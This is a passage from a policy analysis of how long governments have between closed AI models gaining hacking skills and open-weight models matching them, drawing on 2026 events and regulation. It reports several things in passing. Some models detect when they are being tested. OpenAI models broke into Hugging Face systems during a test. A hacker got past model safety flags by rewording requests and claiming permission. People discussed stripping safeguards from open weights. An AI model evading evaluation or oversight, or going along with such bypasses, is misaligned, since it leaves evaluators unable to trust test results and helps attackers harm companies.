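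Delaying training postpones the capability itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

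That is about a twentieth of the six weeks. An effect this small is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Those days would lengthen the runway only for a government already preparing based on a forecast. A government that waits for a test result would start 2 or 3 days later. If developers of open models kept working at full speed in the meantime, that government might have slightly less time. In the same announcement, Anthropic paused general release of its new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That could affect the runway more, because it limits what rivals can copy.

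### Faster progress within the same lag

A lag of four months covers more progress than it used to. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Its estimate in early 2025 was about seven months. If the doubling time is d, then over a lag of L months the task length grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Lag | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
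|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current rate of progress, an open model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 hours, compared with 18 at the earlier rate. Today's four-month lag therefore represents as much progress as nearly eight months did at the earlier rate.

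Higher spending on each task does not seem to fully explain the acceleration. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a doubling time of around three months even when it counted only results achieved under strict cost limits. It cautions that, among tasks of the same length, models may succeed mostly on the cheaper ones. But if the finding holds, attackers can afford the extra capability, not just well-funded laboratories.

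Epoch AI's index of general capability also shows this change. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 represents more than six months of progress. This is another reason to prefer Epoch's stricter estimate of a six-month lag to its headline figure of four months.

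Faster progress brings more new capabilities in the same period, so runways overlap more often. Assessments also go out of date sooner. By the time a ministry has spent four months studying a closed model, the best available one may handle tasks twice as long. For a single fixed capability, though, the pace makes no difference once the lag is known. A government with four months to prepare for one kind of attack has four months however quickly models improve at everything else.

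Faster progress could eventually lengthen the lag too. Companies with the most computing power can run the most AI researchers, so Epoch expects their lead over poorer rivals to widen if AI begins to speed up research substantially. Open models would then arrive later, but the gap in capability between the frontier models governments had seen and the models the public could download would be larger.

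### Improving weights after their release

So far the runway has ended when a new open model appears. But people can also improve a model that is already out by training it further or giving it better tools. This doesn't require a new base model, so there may be no release date for officials to watch.

DeepSeek did this publicly in January 2025. It took several Qwen2.5 models, whose weights Alibaba had already published, and trained them on answers from its new reasoning model, R1. Epoch lists the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, and on GPQA, the PhD-level science exam:

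| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model came within about ten points of R1 on both tests, and it is within the size range that Epoch found would fit on one gaming card. R1 is far too large for that. An official who had tested the original Qwen and found it harmless would have had to test it again after the upgrade. Distilling R1 also took relatively little training data, which Epoch estimates at around 4 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch thinks MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

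The smaller models gained less, so an old model cannot learn every new skill. Further training can still make a large difference in a narrow field. It made GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building exploits, without a new base model. Z.ai has far more computing power and expertise than a criminal group, but others with enough of both could attempt something similar with weights they have already downloaded. Better tools, such as a good harness, can also improve a model's abilities without any training.

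Governments get a warning if a new technique first appears in a closed model and others apply it to open weights months later. If somebody discovers the technique while working with open weights and publishes it, the first credible sign of it comes on the same day it becomes generally available. The runway is then zero, and only defences already in place can help.

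## How long monitoring, rule-making and defence take

A runway of zero is the extreme case, and governments usually get some warning. For hacking, AISI estimates 4 to 7 months, based on its tests. In that time, officials can test a model and issue an emergency order. They can't write a major law, develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's old computers unless the work is well under way before the warning comes.

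### The NTIA's monitoring plan

The US government has had a plan for using the runway since 2024. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on open models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report, NTIA (2024), came out on July 30, 2024, nine months after the order. That is quick for a government study but longer than the entire 2026 runway for hacking capabilities. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, praised the administration for meeting all of the order's 270-day deadlines.

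NTIA's *Recommendations* advised against restricting open models at the time, because evidence of their marginal risk (the risk they add to what people can already do with other tools) was too limited. It also advised the government to prepare to restrict later models. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set beforehand and act if a model crossed one. For each danger, they would keep a file with at least one indicator, its threshold and possible responses. In an invented example, the danger is a novice making a pathogen, the indicator is a model's score at solving laboratory problems, the threshold is a trained technician's score, and one response is compulsory screening of DNA orders.

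The most useful indicators would come from closed models, because their current abilities are a good guide to what open models will do later. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. It also told the government to measure what it called the "policymaking runway", because restrictions on a capability work best before any open model has it.

NTIA was planning for a longer runway than today's. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes estimates of the lag from companies and campaigners. One was six months to a year and another was about a year and a half. Meta replied that nobody could give a general figure.

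Thresholds set in advance save time, but they go out of date. The 2023 order defined the models it covered partly by size, with a threshold of tens of billions of parameters. By the time NTIA reported, Meta had an 8-billion-parameter model that beat its earlier 70-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

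*Beyond the Binary* recounts that President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report came out. Parts of the plan have survived under other names. CAISI compares new open models with earlier closed ones, which is the measurement NTIA asked for. In June 2026 another executive order told agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). That gives the government an indicator and a threshold for one danger. The government can still do little when a model crosses the threshold, because the order rules out compulsory licensing and only invites the developer to share the model.

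### What evaluators need

Testing itself is fairly fast. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it 22 days later, on July 8. It published a summary on July 17.

Those 22 days are a good guide to how long testers need when their tests are ready, but they came after the runway, which ended on June 16 for anything GLM-5.2 was the first open model to do. Testers can use the runway only if they examine the first closed model with the ability. If they start on the day of its release and take 22 days, a four-month runway has about 100 days left when they finish. If they get the model a month early, they can finish before release and still have the full four months.

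The June order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its wider release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House delayed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An assessment as fast as CAISI's would leave about a week of the 30 days to investigate anything alarming. Developers can also decline to take part. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

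Early results can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions about other settings from test results. A government that gets a reassuring result in three weeks may still have to test the model again once people are using it.

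Evaluators also need enough staff to keep up. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. Three leading open models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) came out between June and August 2026. A team that evaluated them one at a time, at 22 days each, would have needed 66 days, not counting any work on closed models.

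Good tests take much longer to build than to run. CAISI and Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and released their first benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISI had just changed its name to CAISSI) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on them. The best were right about 67% of the time, and models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The 20 months include setting up the partnership and choosing a subject, so the next benchmark may take less time.

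Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, stressed that the questions have to stay secret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances quickly. It recommends agreeing beforehand on events that would trigger a new assessment, such as a model completing a weeks-long software project by itself.

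When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can test the model for as long as they like without asking permission, and retrain it as an attacker would. But they can no longer find out what people do with it. CSET points out that altered versions often get less rigorous testing than the original. Many of these versions are visible on sites such as Hugging Face, though a criminal has no reason to upload one. A bad test result can persuade a company to delay a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, but after an open release it can only serve as a warning.

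### Orders, guidance and statutes

An emergency order is the fastest kind of rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. It could move that fast because it relied on powers it already claimed and dealt with one company that could switch its models off.

Guidance from government agencies takes months. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 12 days later than planned, and officials had 60 days to design the voluntary tests. They met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On August 5, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be left out. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) described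 preparations to include open models that reach the frontier. The White House had still not published the testing framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

Two months is fast for a new testing scheme, but the runway for the hacking skills that had alarmed officials began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In August, as officials finished the framework, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The government had spent the runway for that skill deciding how to test models. The framework covered only American models, so it would not have applied to GLM-5.3 even if it had included open models from the start.

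Voluntary agreements with companies are not much faster. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a one-page accord promising safety controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The January deadline is four months after the signing, about as long as the shortest estimate of the hacking runway. None of the Chinese companies that publish the leading open models signed the accord.

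Congress is usually slower still. In June 2026 a proposed federal AI law was still only a bipartisan discussion draft, which would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and bills the old one has not passed will lapse. If a closed model showed a new hacking skill in early December 2026, an open model might match it between April and July 2027. The new Congress would have three to six months to write, pass and implement a law.

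Congress has occasionally passed laws faster than that. In 2024, Congress took seven weeks to pass the law ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. But the law gave the owner about nine months to comply, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. States can also act on their own. California's law on frontier AI safety began as a bill in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A year is fast for such a law, but it is still longer than the highest estimate for the hacking runway.

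### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them before the law passed. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties for these models began a year later. The Commission could not enforce them until a year after that (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

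| Date | Stage | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act comes into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers of models under a free and open licence are exempt from this unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Providers of models above this threshold must assess and reduce dangers such as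 cyberattacks and biological incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

The leading open models are therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The computing limit, like the American limit based on parameters, will go out of date as training methods improve. The Commission can change the limit or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to know about the model first.

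In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

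The Commission took more than five years to get these powers, but it used them quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 27 days after enforcement began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. A law that takes years to put in place can therefore make later responses fast, because officials facing a new danger will not have to ask for powers first.

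They can only respond to dangers they know about. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The powers are also weakest against a model that is already open. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw the model from the European market, but copies people have downloaded will keep working.

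### How long defences take

Defences matter most once a model's weights are public, and patching software is the quickest of the main ones. A 2021 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, normally gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix newly identified flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Most organisations are slower, and Lbath and colleagues noted that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

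On March 14, 2017, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack would exploit. The attack began 59 days later, on May 12, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Hospitals were vulnerable because they had not installed the fix, or could not do so without interrupting equipment they needed.

The June 2026 order tried to speed up this part of the work. Levi and colleagues list a 30-day deadline for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Officials also had 30 days to prioritise defending national security systems. The order also sought to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These deadlines are for starting the work, and a utility with one overstretched technician may need much longer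 to finish it.

Some old systems can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer supports them. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office identified the ten federal systems most in need of modernising, which were about 8 to 51 years old. Replacing such a system takes years, because the owner has to find the money, choose a supplier and move the data without stopping the service. Within a few months, though, the owner can disconnect it from the internet or limit which other machines can reach it.

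Screening DNA orders is technically simpler but involves many companies. The October 2023 order on AI also called for rules on this, and the White House science office published them in April 2024. From April 2025, 18 months after the order, buyers with federal research money were due to use only companies that followed the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. A company that already screens its orders could add a newly worrying sequence to its checks much faster than a government could get every company to start screening.

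Of all the defences, new vaccines take the longest to produce relative to how urgently people would need them. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the US authorised its first vaccine against the disease 11 months later. No earlier vaccine for a new disease had come close to that speed, and this one relied on years of research into related viruses. Fully vaccinating half the world's population took about another year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the 11 months to 100 days. That would fit within the shortest runway, but only if the factories, trial plans and prototype vaccines already existed.

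Even a vaccine that can be developed in 100 days might not be ready in time, because nobody may know which vaccine to make. A test can show that a model helps novices to make pathogens without showing which pathogen an attacker will choose. If the pathogen is unfamiliar, work on a vaccine could begin only after the attack, when the runway has already ended. During the runway, governments can prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as protective masks, better ventilation and early detection.

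### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. The AI Act, for example, took five years to come into full effect for general-purpose models. NTIA described a version of the problem specific to open models, warning that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had released a model with a dangerous ability. Faster lawmaking would not solve this version, because lawmakers would still have to wait for the evidence.

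David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same choice for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

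Open weights make Collingridge's dilemma worse. He had in mind technologies such as the car, which became harder to control over decades as cities grew around them. Control over an open model's weights disappears on the day of release, so a government that waits for proof of harm from the model is too late to stop its release.

Closed models partly get around the dilemma, because officials can see an ability while somebody can still control it. Officials could not study a city full of cars before one existed, but they can test a closed model and get a fair idea of what anyone will be able to download some months later. These tests measure what a model can do but not how many people will misuse it, so the evidence is incomplete. It is still much better than what governments had in most of the cases Collingridge worried about, provided that they have decided beforehand which result would make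 them act.

### What fits into four to seven months

The table compares the measures with the hacking runway. Biology may have a different one, but nobody has measured it reliably.

| Measure | Example | Time taken | Fits into 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patching by government agencies | US directive of 2021 | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Emergency order to a closed developer | US restrictions on Anthropic, 2026 | Under 3 weeks, including removal | Yes |
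| Assessing a model with existing tests | CAISI and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 22 days | Yes |
| Designing a voluntary testing scheme | US order of June 2026 | 2 months | Yes |
| New safety controls inside companies | US accord, 2026–27 | 4 months | Barely |
| Patching 90% of a company's machines | Finding cited by Lbath and colleagues | Over 6 months | Only at the long end, if at all |
| Government study of open models | NTIA, 2023–24 | 9 months | No |
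| New vaccine | Covid-19, 2020 | 11 months | Only with groundwork that aims at 100 days |
| State law | California, 2025–26 | 12 months | No |
| National rules on DNA screening | US, 2023–25 | 18 months | No |
| New government benchmark | CAISI and Scale AI, 2025–26 | 20 months | Only if built beforehand |
| Major new law | EU AI Act, 2021–26 | 63 months | No |
| Replacing old computer systems | US federal systems | Years | No |

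The measures that fit within the runway all rely on something that already existed, such as a set of tests, a legal power or a team that knows how to install patches. Preparation can also shorten the time a measure takes. A government without a benchmark may need 20 months to produce one, but with a good stock of benchmarks it can assess a new model in about three weeks.

Measures that would each fit within the runway may take too long when done one after another. Suppose officials test a closed model for 22 days, spend two months on guidance and then give agencies two weeks to patch. This takes a little over three months, leaving one to four months of a four- to seven-month runway. If the organisations at risk are ordinary companies that need six months to patch, the total is almost nine months and the defences are two to five months late. If those companies start patching on the first day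 of testing, they finish in six months, which is within a seven-month runway but two months too late for a four-month one.

Governments would have to start the slowest measures on the basis of a forecast. If the runway in biology were as long as the one in hacking, work on DNA screening rules that take 18 months would have to start 11 to 14 months before the closed model appeared. Work on a law that took as long as the AI Act would have to start more than four and a half years before the model appeared.

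## What happened in 2026

Governments went through one complete policy runway in 2026, for AI models' ability to build exploits. It began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and ended between four and five months later, in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at this one skill. Officials spent much of that time deciding how to handle closed American models, and they had no say over the Chinese release.

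### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at hacking. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* mentions that the model found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, and others that had gone unnoticed for decades in OpenBSD, an operating system, and FFmpeg, a video program. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including big technology companies and banks, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said on June 2 that it had added another 150 organisations, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

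In the US government's first visible response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms soon after the April announcement and warned them about the model. Formal steps took longer. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), as OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier. The executive order on voluntary testing followed on June 2. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, many AI companies had wanted a shorter government review than the draft proposed, and the final order shortened it.

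By then the defenders' head start had lasted about two months. In that time Mythos had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, by Anthropic's own count (Insurance Journal, 2026). Fixing them went far more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck later counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that the software's maintainers knew about, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November.

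That is a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and the count probably leaves out fixes that banks and technology companies made to their private code. But even if the ledger recorded only one fix in ten, more than half of the reported flaws would still be open. Glasswing gave defenders plenty of warning about individual flaws, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up.

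Restricting Mythos Preview also did not stop others from doing some of the same work. According to R Street, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results within weeks by running several older open models in parallel on the same programs. R Street opposes treating open models as a threat and emphasizes this result. But the firms had an easier job because they knew which programs to search, and finding a flaw takes less skill than building a working exploit for it.

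### The June 12 order

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as the restricted Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. The US government and AISI had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the model's abilities can't have surprised the government. Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the government letter that led it to switch off both models for everyone.

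Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced that he was withdrawing "the controls in the June 12 letter", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the letter as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

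Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one, in which somebody asked Fable 5 to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws. The flaws found were minor and already known, and the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* also found that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what the report behind the order described. If so, the runway for this ability had ended before the order restricted it.

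Officials may have feared a more general jailbreak than the one they had seen. It would have given users access to the rest of Fable's hacking skills, which no open model had in June. Testers had not found such a jailbreak, but Anthropic thought it likely that somebody eventually would. That risk makes a short shutdown to check the safeguards easier to defend, though the government never published its reasoning. Politics makes the order harder to interpret, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

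The government lifted its controls in stages. In a letter dated June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

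Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would have been useful on June 12, when the company and the government could not agree on whether a jailbreak was trivial or dangerous. The shutdown left defenders who relied on Mythos 5 without it for two weeks, about a tenth of the whole runway, although Anthropic's other models kept working.

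### GLM-5.2 and the Five Eyes warning

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16. CAISI rated its hacking ability level with that of a closed model from February, so it was no replacement for Mythos 5. But it was free, and nobody could switch it off. Z.ai's founder took advantage of the timing by publicly regretting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". The order came too late to have caused the release, but it may well have won GLM-5.2 some users. R Street reports that hackers on Russian-language sites were soon discussing how to strip out the model's safeguards.

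On June 22, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with software its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies admitted none of this advice was new.

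The forecast was right. GLM-5.3's weights came out 64 days later. But the warning came when roughly half the runway had gone, and it included no deadlines. By late August, a company that acted on it immediately could have sped up its patching and taken some machines offline, but it would have had little chance of replacing its old systems.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got around each flag by wording the request less aggressively and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open model on his own computer. For routine hacking like this, serious misuse came before a good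 enough open model did, so a government that assumed it had until the release of open weights to respond would have overestimated its runway.

### Kimi K3 and the order on open models

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16 and said that it would publish the weights by July 27. That gave governments up to 11 days in which the model was public but nobody could download it. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version together and published their results on July 23, a week after the launch, whereas CAISI had taken 22 days with GLM-5.2.

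Working this quickly made the evaluators' results less precise. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. They still found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

That left four days before the promised release, less than the two weeks American agencies normally get for urgent patches. Neither government had the power to delay the release. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that the weights were live by the end of the month.

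Meanwhile, US officials were discussing whether to restrict open models. On July 12 Lambert wrote that many sources were describing White House talks about a new executive order, probably limited to Chinese models and government use. He feared it would lead within six months to a ban or an indefinite delay for any open model clearly better than GLM-5.2. Two days later a senior official would not rule out further action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

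President Trump does not appear to have issued the order, and no draft is public, so its requirements are not known outside the government. He signed two AI-related orders on September 29. According to Crowell & Moring, one directs officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the other adds a chatbot to a government website. On October 4 he announced a task force, which has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

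The closest thing to the rumoured order is a much narrower Department of Homeland Security order that bars DeepSeek's models from the systems of civilian federal agencies. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that it became public in October. The order fits Lambert's guess about government use of Chinese models, but it covers only one developer.

### The White House testing framework

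On August 4, White House staff showed AI companies the framework for the voluntary tests. It applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither phrase, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. During the 30-day review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model.

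The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials had considered restrictions on open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued against any formal regulation, saying it would be obsolete within 48 hours. He was exaggerating, but the computing and size limits in earlier rules soon became outdated.

The framework's exclusion of Chinese models made less difference than the headlines suggested. A voluntary American scheme could not have forced Moonshot or Z.ai to hand anything over, and CAISI had just tested Kimi K3 without such a scheme. Early warning of the capabilities open models will gain has to come from closed models, which the framework covers.

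Two other choices matter more for the runway. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. A company may see a dangerous ability in its own tests months earlier, but the government would hear of it only in the last 30 days before release. The White House also kept both the framework and the hacking tests secret, so a hospital or water company that needs the warning will get it only if officials decide to pass it on.

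### GLM-5.3's eleven-day head start

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

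The delay was shorter than promised. Z.ai released the weights on August 25, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, which is based on a check of the download page on September 2. The partners therefore had 11 days. By September 2, people had downloaded the model about 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times. Volunteers had already made compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

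Eleven days gives defenders very little time. Commey's formula gives a window of that length about a 6% chance of success, assuming defenders need six months on average and using the baseline rate for adversaries, and it overestimates the chance for short windows. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Glasswing's record suggests that maintainers would have fixed few of them by August 25. The delay may have helped Z.ai improve its safeguards, though those offer little protection in a downloaded copy.

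Organisations have to register to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's best hacking models, and this restriction has no end date, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test a few weeks earlier. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had stopped the leading American models from helping.

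On August 14, news reports made it public that a model close to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits would soon be free to download. This was the clearest warning of the year and included a date, but it came far too late for governments to start any response that takes a long time.

### The House report

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. It found that these models were already common across the economy, that much of their use was hard to track, and that no American open model matched them on price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

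Airbnb said it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so spending data would not have revealed that they used the models.

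The chairs compared this with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. To avoid a repeat, the chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national programme to build American open models.

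Most of these measures address a different danger from the one a runway gives governments time to prepare for. Banning Chinese models in federal agencies may protect the agencies from hidden faults in the models, but criminals can still download GLM-5.3. An American open-model programme could even shorten future runways if its models overtook the Chinese ones.

The committees began their inquiry in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, and took seven months, which is quick for Congress. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out during the inquiry. Any bill based on the report would have had about six weeks to pass before that Congress ended.

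### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that they had told the US government first, but they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

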